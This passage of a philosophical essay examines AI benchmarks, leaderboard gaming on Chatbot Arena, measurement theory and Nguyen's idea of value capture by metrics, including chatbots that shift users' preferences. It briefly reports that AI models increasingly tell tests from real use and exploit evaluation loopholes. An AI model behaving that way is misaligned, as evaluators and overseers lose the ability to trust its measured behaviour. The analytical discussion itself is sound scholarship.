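This history is good evidence that researchers used benchmarks to decide which methods and papers counted, but weaker evidence about what they would have built without them. Computing power became much cheaper and datasets much larger in the same years, and Koch and Peterson themselves think deep learning overtook its rivals because it benefited more from both. Researchers might eventually have adopted it under any sensible way of judging methods.

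### From a survey of colleagues to "general AI"

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object more to the claims people base on benchmarks than to the benchmarks themselves. For example, ImageNet's creators hoped to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Their other main example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tests whose leaderboard opened in 2018.

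GLUE's creators began with an informal survey of colleagues, who proposed 30 tasks. They dropped those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement, and ended up with eight or nine. In several of these, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The creators did not derive the tasks from a theory of what understanding a language involves. Raji and colleagues point out that the tasks did not properly test negation or pragmatics, the ways people mean more than they literally say.

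GLUE's overall score is the unweighted average of its task scores. Its harder successor, SuperGLUE, is scored the same way and has eight tasks, four of which involve answering questions.

Averaging makes the overall result depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose people score 90 on every task, while a program scores 96 on the four question-answering tasks and 86 on the other four. The program averages 91, so it beats people overall despite doing worse on half the tasks. If only one of the eight tasks involved answering questions, the program would average about 87, below people's 90.

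Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar problem in real comparisons of methods. Small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially change how the methods rank, which researchers call the benchmark lottery. (Timothy Nguyen works at Google DeepMind and is not the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen.)

The average score across tasks, like any measure that puts different things on one scale, also treats a point on one task as equal to a point on another. Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, thought that 80% accuracy might be enough for distinguishing irises, but that perhaps 99% is needed to judge whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

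The last step came in January 2021, when Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI." The claim had grown much more than the test had since the survey of colleagues.

Orr and Kang write that it is now nearly impossible to think of a recognised machine-learning task apart from the benchmarks that "effectively define and represent" it. But Raji and colleagues can say that GLUE falls short of language understanding only because they mean something other than a high GLUE score by language understanding. They kept an older standard, as Campbell did when he criticised the body count.

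### When the public votes

Some leaderboards rank chatbots by people's votes rather than against an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. On the Arena's scale, a chatbot that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

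In this ranking, a better answer is one that more voters prefer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find an answer, not how well a system does on long tasks with real consequences.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) doubted that the Arena measured even voters' preferences fairly. They combined data on about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, so they had a stake in the result, which they acknowledge.

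"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. In March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions there.

Publishing only the best score helps a company even if the versions it tested are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so luck could easily explain the difference, but a company that published only the higher score would still benefit from it. Margins of that size imply a standard deviation of about ten points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

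When the researchers entered two different versions of a model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. They also simulated testing more versions, but they report conflicting gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

Companies can also train on the prompts they receive. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To test how useful the data were for training, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different data mixtures. They then had GPT-4o compare each version's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of one of Meta's Llama models. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

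| Share of training data from the Arena | Contests won on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's success on Arena prompts but didn't improve its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. This is fairly good evidence that companies with more of the data have an advantage, although an AI judge was used instead of human voters. The model may also have become better at everyday questions that MMLU leaves out, so the result doesn't show that the improvement was worthless.

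Whether these practices count as gaming depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Publishing the highest of 27 scores is misleading even if quality means whatever voters prefer, because the highest score is partly luck and fresh votes on the same model would probably lower it. Training on Arena data is harder to condemn, because if quality means pleasing Arena voters, a model that has learned to please them has improved.

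The Arena's users are an unusual group, though. In one set of 33,000 samples from the site, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. The group also changes. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a chatbot with good Russian became better by the Arena's standard without changing. Its score could reflect this only if people still saw its answers. The site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

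### Capability as something that tests estimate

The opposing view is that capability is a real property of a system, and tests estimate it well or badly, as a thermometer estimates temperature. Highleyman's punch cards support this view. The inventors who reported 78.4% were wrong about how well their method could read other people's handwriting, and they would have been just as wrong if nobody had made the cards.

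The success of benchmarks is also easier to explain if they track something real. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says of benchmarks that "they shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, because people who keep testing on the same data eventually fit their methods to its quirks, but machine-learning researchers put their test data online for everyone.

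A real property can still be hard to estimate. Nguyen recalls a well-known finding that image classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. A test that showed cows only in fields would overestimate such a classifier's ability, and researchers could discover the mistake by testing it on photographs of cows on a beach.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers can't estimate capability without some theory of what it is, and that every benchmark already assumes one, usually without saying so. Reporting the percentage of correct answers assumes the simplest theory, which psychologists developed for human tests in the early twentieth century:

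observed score = true score + random error

This resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's equation for Goodhart's law, except that the errors here average out to zero and have no connection with ability.

Item response theory, which many designers of standardised tests now use, also takes account of which questions someone got right. In its simplest general form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b reflects the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Suppose a test has two questions of medium difficulty (b = 0), one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5. One system answers only the first question correctly, and another only the second. Both score 50%, but the ability that best fits their answers is about 0.86 for the first system and −0.86 for the second.

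A third theory replaces overall ability with a list of separate skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction, so a system that can't subtract will usually get it wrong however well it adds.

All these theories treat mistakes as random once ability is taken into account, which is roughly reasonable for people. This assumption often fails for AI systems, because rewording a question can change their performance systematically. Most benchmarks use a single wording for each question, so the errors may not cancel out. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state which theory they use and to account for natural variations in wording.

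They also accept that no single theory is best for every purpose. This partly supports the other side, because the two-question test has no winner until somebody chooses a theory. But the choice only affects how to summarise the systems' answers, not which questions each system got right.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring how well and how reliably a system performs across many tasks, rather than looking for a hidden property called intelligence. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles often treated as a test of intelligence, with their scores on the Arena, and found that models that scored higher on one did not necessarily score higher on the other. Their approach avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but somebody still has to choose the tasks, as GLUE's creators did.

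#### Do economic benchmarks measure anything new?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found much more agreement between tests. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and covered 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning-effort setting. Of these, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they represented paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

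Zhu used two tests, with rules largely fixed in advance, to check whether the economic benchmarks measured anything that the others did not. The structural test used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. After Zhu adjusted for models' release dates, the four economic benchmarks did not meet the plan's rule for forming a factor of their own, which they should have done if economic tasks required a distinct ability.

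Zhu tested prediction by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven, first using only their average and then using three factors. If one ability explained nearly everything, the average should have predicted the scores about as well as the factors did. On the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. With scores in standard units, the factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

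The structural test found no separate economic ability, while the predictive test found that a single index misses some predictive information. These results are compatible because, with only 96 configurations, a second ability would have to be large to appear as a factor, whereas a small gain in prediction is easier to detect. The gain is not specific to economic tasks, since the three factors also helped to predict the other eight benchmarks. The advantage reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although these predicted the economic scores less well overall.

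A strong common factor could come from a real general capability, or from developers working toward the same benchmarks. Release date explains about half of the variance in the factor (R² = 0.505). Newer models have better data and training methods, but their developers have also had longer to work on the benchmarks that buyers look at. If every company aims at the same leaderboard, scores on its tasks will tend to rise together even if the tasks have little else in common.

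Adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models Zhu could not rule out that the true reduction was zero. The adjustment removes real improvement along with any effect of aiming at the tests. Both of Zhu's analyses use only scores from the leaderboard, so neither can show whether those scores predict how well a model does a job.

### Time horizons and what is easy to score

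METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR estimated that the time horizons of leading models on its mostly software tasks had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour.

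Hours are easier to interpret than a percentage on a test that every new model has mastered, but they still depend on the success rate the evaluator requires. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take people about half an hour. Both figures are now out of date. The later one is shorter, probably because it used a stricter standard. A system that completes a long task half the time may be reliable only on much shorter ones. A time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks, so a one-hour horizon in software does not mean that a system can do an hour of a social worker's job.

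Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, who found that this had happened to nearly half of 60 benchmarks. This is a problem for the view that benchmarks fully define capability. If capability were only what the tests score, models that all scored near the top would be about equally capable, and nobody would need a harder test. A defender of that view might reply that evaluators redefine capability whenever they write new tasks. But evaluators want harder tasks because they think strong systems still differ after passing the old ones, and they can't base that belief on the old scores.

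Another difficulty, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This is a problem only if the tests were meant to measure how the models behave elsewhere.

Recent evidence also counts against the idea of a single general capability. Bengio and colleagues call AI systems' abilities "jagged". In February 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in longer tasks. A strong common factor among twelve benchmarks can't rule out such gaps, because it reflects only the tasks on the leaderboard, and tasks that are hard to score seldom become benchmarks.

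Some abilities may lag behind others partly because developers build what they can score. A program can check a proof or run tests on code millions of times during training, but no program can reliably grade a history lesson. Nguyen suggests that AI systems still struggle to keep learning over long periods partly because there is no strong benchmark for that ability. Raji and colleagues describe a similar effect in the 1960s, when chess programs that searched many moves ahead played well, so researchers concentrated on that method and neglected other problems.

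There are other explanations. Open-ended tasks may be harder for current methods, or systems may be improving at them in ways that are difficult to see. Training on checkable tasks may even help with open-ended ones.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could list 20 abilities that lack good benchmarks, write benchmarks for ten chosen at random, and two years later have experts judge how much AI systems had improved at each of the 20, without knowing which ten had been chosen. If the systems had improved more at the ten with benchmarks, the benchmarks would have helped cause the extra improvement.

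### What a benchmark settles and what it changes

Orr and Kang compare a shared dataset to a basketball court, whose lines determine which shots are worth three points. The lines also give players a reason to practise long shots, but becoming good at them takes years, and some players never do.

A benchmark likewise has a constitutive role and a causal one. The model with the highest score on SuperGLUE holds the SuperGLUE record by definition. A conference that accepts only papers with record scores also makes the score part of what counts as a contribution. But whether the model can find the risky clause in a contract depends on its data and training. The benchmark can affect these only through what people do in response to it, such as hiring staff or choosing a different method.

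In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) makes the stronger claim that measuring instruments, including AI benchmarks, "help constitute what is observed." One piece of evidence is that Google's model LaMDA answered questions about family differently when the wording changed slightly. This is persuasive for opinions, since a questionnaire can't discover a model's view about family if the model has no settled view. It is much less persuasive for capability, because the wording of a request may affect whether a model finds a proof but not whether the proof is valid.

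The best evidence of what AI systems can do comes from tasks that mattered to people before anyone used them to test AI. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. Anyone can check the new method by working through the algebra. Mathematicians had wanted methods that needed fewer multiplications for decades, and their standard for a correct method does not depend on AI benchmarks.

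Solved problems are biased evidence too, because people rarely hear about the failed attempts. Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so they are poor evidence of how well AI systems do open-ended work.

Workplace use covers a much wider range of tasks, but the number of users is a poor check on capability. Zhu notes that organisations rely on leaderboards when they decide what to buy, so a model may be popular because of its score. The results of the work are a better check. A company could randomly assign similar customer complaints to a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked model, then count how many customers had to write again about the same problem. If the higher-ranked model did no better, its rank was a poor guide to that job, even if every researcher had agreed to call it more capable.

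## How metrics can replace a person's own values

A person can adopt a metric without debating it, and sometimes without noticing. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's target. Their Fitbits measured walking but not friendship, and Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

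### What counts as value capture

In Nguyen's definition, value capture happens when three things are true:

- A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
- Something around them, often an institution, presents an explicit statement of a value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
- That statement, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

The "person" can also be a group, such as a university department or a government.

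A person can use a metric without letting it replace her own values. A Fitbit user may want to be fit in a sense that is hard to put into words, which includes feeling good in her body and moving without clumsiness. She aims for a step count for a few months, then asks herself whether she feels any better, and keeps, changes or drops the target accordingly. Similarly, an applicant who wants to work on immigration reform may check the law school rankings, because a prestigious degree brings influence, and still choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better.

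Nguyen also excludes values that people borrow and then adapt. A friend taught him to love jazz by explaining the thrill of live improvisation, and he later found his own reasons for liking it. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, his taste had still matched hers exactly.

A metric can replace a person's values in two ways. In wholesale capture, people change what they say they value. Someone who chose a career for the joy of it now says that the point is money. In application capture, people describe their values as they always did, but use the metric to judge each case. An academic may still say she cares about truth and understanding, while judging every article she writes by its citations and the rank of the journal. She may then let the metric direct her career by writing more articles like the ones that scored well.

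A survey could easily miss application capture, because the academic's standard changes but she would still describe her values the same way. Nguyen's main example may be of this kind. He relies on a later book by Espeland and Sauder, who read online discussions among law school applicants. According to Nguyen, most of these applicants aimed to get into the "best" school and took that to mean the highest ranked. They could have sincerely said all along that they wanted a good legal education.

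### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) ranks countries by a single number based on life expectancy, education and income. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched it through the United Nations in 1990 as a rival to gross national product (GNP), which measures only economic output. Amartya Sen, who helped to design it, at first opposed combining so much in one figure. According to Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005), Haq replied that they needed "a measure of the same level of vulgarity as GNP", but one that took more account of how people live. Sen changed his mind when nearly every newspaper covered the report. According to Levine's *putting facts, values, and strategies together*, Sen later said in a talk that the work had taken him only a few hours, and called the result a "vulgar index".

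Nguyen's account of what happened next comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The committee behind the index published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Readers largely ignored the report, and governments around the world became very keen to climb the ranking, even though a higher rank brought no concrete reward. Nguyen concludes that the index captured whole governments.

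The World Bank's Doing Business indicators, which scored countries on how easy their laws made it to run a company, helped determine who received aid, so Georgia's government had a practical reason to make raising its scores a priority. But governments also care about being embarrassed, even when an indicator carries no reward. *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (Davis, Kingsbury and Merry, 2012) examines how three leading British and American publications covered four indicators, including the Human Development Index. Journalists debated an indicator in its first year or two, but a few years later they mostly reported its results as plain facts about a country. A minister who expects such coverage has a reason to want a better rank, even while privately thinking the index is silly.

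The economist John Kay doubts that the index has much influence on people's judgement. In *Do not discount what you cannot measure*, he argues that if Iceland did not rank near the top and Sierra Leone near the bottom, people would change the index rather than their opinion of the countries. This is probably true of extreme cases, but few people have a firm opinion about which of two middling countries is doing better, so a ranking can influence them more. Law school rankings seem to have worked similarly. The reputations they affected most were those of the schools professors knew least about.

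Sen warned in *A Decade of Human Development* (2000) that it would be a "great mistake" to concentrate too much on the index. He thought its real merit was to draw attention to many different aspects of people's lives. He also explained why single measures are hard to dislodge. Once people agree that there has to be exactly one measure of progress, income looks like a sensible choice, because no other single measure is obviously better. Requiring a single measure rules out the view of critics who care about health, freedom and education together, since they can't name one replacement.

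### Why capture could be harmful even when people choose it

People often want a metric to take over, as when they buy a Fitbit because they know its numbers will motivate them to exercise. Nguyen once tried to argue that value capture violates a person's autonomy, but he abandoned that argument, partly because everyone gets many of their values from other people. His current argument is about how well a value fits the person who holds it.

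The argument starts from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people learn what to value by trying it. They take up an aim, notice whether it leaves them absorbed or bored, and adjust. Nguyen did this with rock climbing. Climbers grade routes by difficulty, and he tried to climb harder and harder ones until he stopped improving and began to dread his climbing days. He then switched to climbing interesting routes as delicately as he could, and enjoyed it again.

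Institutions need measures that don't vary with local context. Nguyen borrows an example from Porter's history of quantification. Land in England was once measured in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size whatever the quality of the land, so a clerk in a distant office can record acres and add them up. But that quality is what matters most to soldiers who are given land. If a king gives two soldiers ten acres each, one may get a good living and the other a patch of desert.

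If people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives, and institutional metrics have to stay the same for everyone, then someone who adopts such a metric as a value will probably end up with one that fits them badly. The problem remains even if they adopt the metric willingly. Nguyen compares the choice to the licence agreement on a new phone, which the buyer can accept or refuse but can't edit.

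An obvious response is to design better metrics, and many philosophers now think that measures of value-laden things can be legitimate if their designers follow the values of the people affected. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, argues that these philosophers have not justified the basic premise of their view. Nguyen objects that a measure shared by millions can't fit each of them, however carefully its designers consult. Even targets that a group sets for itself can fail to fit its members' values. The humanities departments at Nguyen's university agreed to demand 5% more academic posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour from the administration. Nguyen would have liked to add creativity, but nobody knew how to track it from year to year.

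The argument is persuasive about hobbies, careers and friendships, where what suits one person may bore another. It is weaker for values that other people depend on. A doctor who adopts her profession's rule of confidentiality without adapting it has taken on an outside value, and her patients are better off for it. Nguyen says only that value capture involves a trade-off, and that people usually see the benefits more clearly than the drawbacks.

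### Why scores are fun in games

Like metrics, games have crude, explicit scores that somebody else invented, yet people play them for pleasure. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) is largely about this puzzle. He told Yascha Mounk in *C. Thi Nguyen on Why Measuring Everything Ruins Everything* that he had long thought metrics were harmful because they were so explicit, until he realised that games were a counterexample.

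Part of his answer is a distinction between a goal and a purpose, which he learned from the philosopher Barbara Herman. When friends meet to play cards, the goal is to win and the purpose is to have fun, so someone who loses but enjoys herself has had a good evening. Players need to care about winning for the game to be fun, but they can drop the goal when the game is over. John and Shelley seem to have forgotten the purpose of their holiday while still holding on to the goal.

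People can also easily change a game or stop playing it. Friends can invent house rules, and nobody needs to compare one group's scores with another's. A university that let each student redefine an A could no longer use grades to compare them. In Audible's *Once you know "The Score," you'll see it everywhere*, Nguyen worries that people stop choosing their own scoring systems and let large institutions set them.

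Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026) reports that David Runciman, writing in the *London Review of Books*, found this division between liberating games and oppressive metrics too binary. There are good reasons to agree. Someone who streams video games for a living can't switch to a more enjoyable game if the audience would leave, while Nguyen has to report his citation figures to administrators but is free to laugh at the figures. Institutional metrics can change too. In 2009, after a campaign by trade unions and others, the World Bank agreed to stop using its indicator on employing workers, which critics said favoured weak labour protection, in decisions about aid. But that campaign involved an international union confederation and an act of Congress. A person acting alone can freely leave most games but can hardly ever change a metric, so there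 is a real difference of degree between the two.

*The Score* also describes how crude scores can help. Nguyen had thought of exercise as a dull way to burn calories. Climbing grades gave him a reason to attempt harder routes, and learning to control his body on them showed him that movement could be beautiful. The same grades made him miserable about five years later. Near the end of the book, he admits that he doesn't "have a great answer" about when to stop (quoted in Martin 2026, *Book Review*).

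### Defences of metrics

Mounk defends metrics with the example of a bakery. Whether it makes two loaves or a hundred matters to the neighbourhood, so somebody has to count. Nguyen agrees, and thinks large shared projects such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions need clear common targets. He proposes "value federalism", by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. People would share targets where coordination is worth the loss of detail, and keep their own values about things like music and family life.

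Metrics can also expose favouritism. If women make up 5% of an organisation's staff but perform as well as men on standard measures, these figures may convince people who would dismiss an individual complaint. Mounk adds that American college admissions tests, though somewhat biased, are much less biased than the personal statements that would replace them, because rich families can pay for help with the statements. Nguyen accepts that blunt numbers can break up a corrupt system, but points out that outsiders often can't tell bias from expertise. He used to think people who claimed to love hard bop jazz were posing, until he learned to hear what they heard.

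These are good reasons to use metrics, but they don't require anyone to adopt a metric as a personal value. A health service can track vaccination rates without its nurses coming to see the rate as the point of nursing. An admissions committee can use test scores to check itself for favouritism and still read the applications.

#### When a false value helps

Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, replies to Nguyen's earlier work on games by defending capture itself. He imagines someone with a history of binge drinking who would ideally have an occasional glass of wine. Each drink carries only a tiny risk of making her an alcoholic, so she can reasonably decide each time that the pleasure is worth it. Together, though, these sensible decisions can add up to a terrible one. If the risk is 1 in 2,000 per drink and she has four drinks a week, her total risk after ten years (2,080 drinks)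 is about 65%.

Ridge describes a woman who would be safer if she believed that she should never drink. He says this value would be wrong in one sense, because it is inaccurate, but right in another, because her life would go better if she held it. He thinks an app such as Nomo, which counts the time since the last drink to the minute and awards chips at milestones, could help her hold it.

This is a real but narrow exception. Careful use of a proxy doesn't explain it, because if she reconsidered the rule every evening in light of everything she values, she would soon be back to deciding about one glass at a time. But the rule suits her because of her own history, and it protects her from one very bad outcome. John and Shelley were in no comparable danger from an evening at the opera. Ridge also finds it plausible that such apps change what people believe about drinking, but he gives no evidence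 that they do.

#### Capture or incentives?

The most serious objection is that people may chase a metric only for what it brings them. Nguyen treats capture as well documented, but most of his evidence shows that behaviour follows metrics, which would also happen if people were just responding to incentives. He concedes this about law school administrators, who had to protect their schools whatever their own values were. Applicants also had incentives if they believed that employers cared about rank. People who discuss rankings online probably care more about them than most people do.

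Applicants' later behavior also raises doubts. Frye and Ryan found that after U.S. News changed its formula and ranks began to jump around, students' choices hardly followed them. Applicants who had come to believe that whichever school ranks highest is the best should have followed the new list. Some may have remained loyal to the old order, which earlier rankings had helped to create, but in that case they were no longer using the metric exactly as given.

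Nguyen's own experience is stronger evidence in one respect, because he reports a change in his sense of what he was trying to do, which an outside observer could not have known. He told an interviewer, in remarks Daily Nous published as *Value Capture in Philosophy*, that he gave up the chance of a well-paid career because he loved questions about beauty and the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank their journals and departments, became obsessed with climbing the rankings, and ended up writing technical philosophy that bored him. But young philosophers need publications to get jobs, so even he may find it hard to say how much of the change was due to the rankings themselves.

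A cleaner test would use a metric that brings no outside reward. Suppose a Fitbit wearer can choose between an hour's walk and an hour's swim. She thinks the swim would do her more good, but the device won't count it, and nobody else will see her total. If she swims on days when the Fitbit is being repaired and walks on days when she wears it, the count is changing her decision, and no outside reward can explain why. Asking her afterwards which hour did her more good would help show whether her idea of health had also changed.

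### Could a chatbot capture its users?

Chatbot users often have the kind of values Nguyen describes. A student may have only a vague sense of what makes an essay good, and Nguyen's definition covers people who adopt a ready-made value instead of working out their own.

The requirement of an explicit statement is harder to meet, because users see the chatbot's answers but never the reward model's scores. A student who reads a hundred answers with headings has seen examples of a standard, but nobody has told her that good answers have headings. She has to work out the pattern herself, and another reader might find a different one. Because the chatbot's standard is open to interpretation in a way that a step count is not, it is also unclear what it would mean for her to adopt it unmodified.

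On the full definition, reading ordinary chatbot answers isn't value capture, even if it changes the reader's taste. Nguyen also gives a shorter version, in which someone adopts an outside value "without adapting it to their particular context". That version doesn't mention an explicit statement, so it could cover the student. His argument about harm would partly apply to her too, because a reward model favours what raters in general prefer, largely regardless of what suits her. Unlike a Fitbit wearer, though, she can ask for something different, and a chatbot will usually leave out headings if she tells it to. That helps if she already knows what she wants, but she may not.

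Other uses of AI come closer to the full definition.

| Situation | Explicit statement of value? | Can the person adjust it? | What capture would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary chatbot answers | No, only examples | Yes, by asking for another style | Judging all writing by whether it resembles the answers |
| Asking a chatbot to mark an essay out of ten | Yes | Partly, by supplying other criteria | Revising until the mark rises, whatever happens to the argument |
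| Using an app that gives a daily wellbeing score | Yes | Usually not | Thinking a day was bad because the score was low |
| Developing a chatbot with a reward model | Yes | Yes, but seldom alone | Calling an answer better because it scored higher |

Application capture is the most likely form in all four. The student who asks for marks may always say that a good essay is clear and honest, but decide every doubtful sentence by checking which version gets the higher mark. The heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment may be another example. They were satisfied with their essays even though they found them less in their own voice, but people who just wanted to finish the task would have given the same answers.

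Developers fit the definition better than their users do. They start with a rich idea of a helpful answer, see the reward model's scores directly, and can use those scores to settle arguments quickly. A team could keep describing its aim as helpfulness long after it had stopped checking what the scores left out. Its members also have ordinary incentives to raise the scores, so here too it is hard to tell capture from a response to incentives.

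AI can also pass on an institution's metric without displaying it. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score' Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of programs that predict student success and target graduation rates, which don't measure growth in curiosity or creativity. If a university built an advice chatbot on such a program, the chatbot might steer students towards easier courses. The students would be following the metric without having adopted it or even knowing it existed.

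#### Scores for a good life

Suppose an app combines sleep, exercise, mood and time with friends into a wellbeing score out of 100. A woman stays up all night with a sick friend, and her score falls from 80 to 55. She may think that of course she is tired, in which case she is using the score as information. But if she decides that the night was bad for her, and next time finds a reason to go home at ten, she has begun to use the score to define a good life.

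A score like this would fit people badly because their needs differ, a point Nguyen takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes. An Olympic athlete may need four years of top performance from a knee, while someone else wants to walk without pain into old age. People differ even more in what they need from a good life. The score could still be useful to officials, who would have reason to investigate if a whole country's score dropped suddenly. Nguyen similarly considers body mass index, the ratio of weight to height squared, a terrible personal goal but a good alarm for public health.

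Some researchers have shown people an AI's assessment of their values. For *AI and My Values* (2026), participants chatted with a chatbot called Day over several weeks, then spent a two-hour interview examining what it had inferred about them. They also compared charts of the values they had reported with charts of the values the AI had inferred. The charts agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.58, according to *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026). Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, and the paper reports that the process changed how people saw themselves.

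Such a chart states a person's values explicitly and in simplified form, which ordinary chatbot answers don't do. Because it describes her in particular, it might fit her better than a step count does. But the research examined how people experienced the charts, and it doesn't show that anyone later made a decision because of one.

Values could also shift without any chart or score. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (*Inauthentic Value Shifts*, 2026) cite emerging evidence that talking to AI can change people's values without their noticing, and think this can alienate people from their own identity. They worry most about users outside the West, because language models tend to reflect American values. Aboodi replies that such shifts are a problem only when they result from manipulation.

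Nguyen's argument gives a reason to disagree with Aboodi, because a value that fits a person badly harms them even if they came to hold it honestly. But the argument also requires showing that the new value fits worse than the old one. A reader who picks up a taste for headings has probably lost very little, while the woman who goes home at ten may have lost much more, even though her score would be higher the next morning.

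## Whether a proxy can still fail after it has shaped its goal

If the woman who goes home at ten comes to believe that a high wellbeing score is what makes a day good, she will agree with her app's score every morning. Her goal will then match the proxy, whereas Goodhart's law predicts that the two will diverge. She may have escaped that problem or lost the ability to notice it.

In the headings example, by the end of retraining the chatbot used four headings and the raters, who had originally wanted two, also wanted four, so the measured error fell to zero. How well each version of the chatbot did depends on whether it is judged by the raters' original preference or their later one.

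| Chatbot | Headings | Gap from raters' taste at the time | Gap from their original taste | Gap from their final taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| In the long run | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Every retraining was an improvement by the raters' taste at the time. By their original taste, however, the second chatbot was perfect and the long-run one is as far off as the first. The arithmetic is correct for every standard, so we can't use it to decide which standard measures failure.

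### Judging by what people want now

The simplest answer is that nothing failed. The chatbot exists to serve its readers, and they want four headings. Anyone who says they should want two is expressing another taste, which was also shaped by something. Research on public services gives this view some support. *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators* criticises the idea that indicators have "unintended consequences" because it relies on doubtful assumptions about what people intended and what the indicators validly measure. If a school had no clear purpose before the tests arrived, critics can hardly complain that the tests diverted it from one.

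But this makes success too easy. A company could fix any bad product by changing what its customers want. The recommender that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would have served him well once he converted, and the Texarkana contractors would have been good teachers if they had persuaded the town.

A defender can reply that people also have views about their own tastes. A reader may want four headings and still be annoyed to learn that a company's training gave her that taste. The chatbot has then failed by her current standards, and we don't need her earlier ones to judge it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't express such views directly, because people in it score the AI's actions but not changes in their own preferences. The reply works for readers who would object if they knew, but not for Bob, who believes somebody showed him the truth and is glad of it.

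### Judging by what people wanted before

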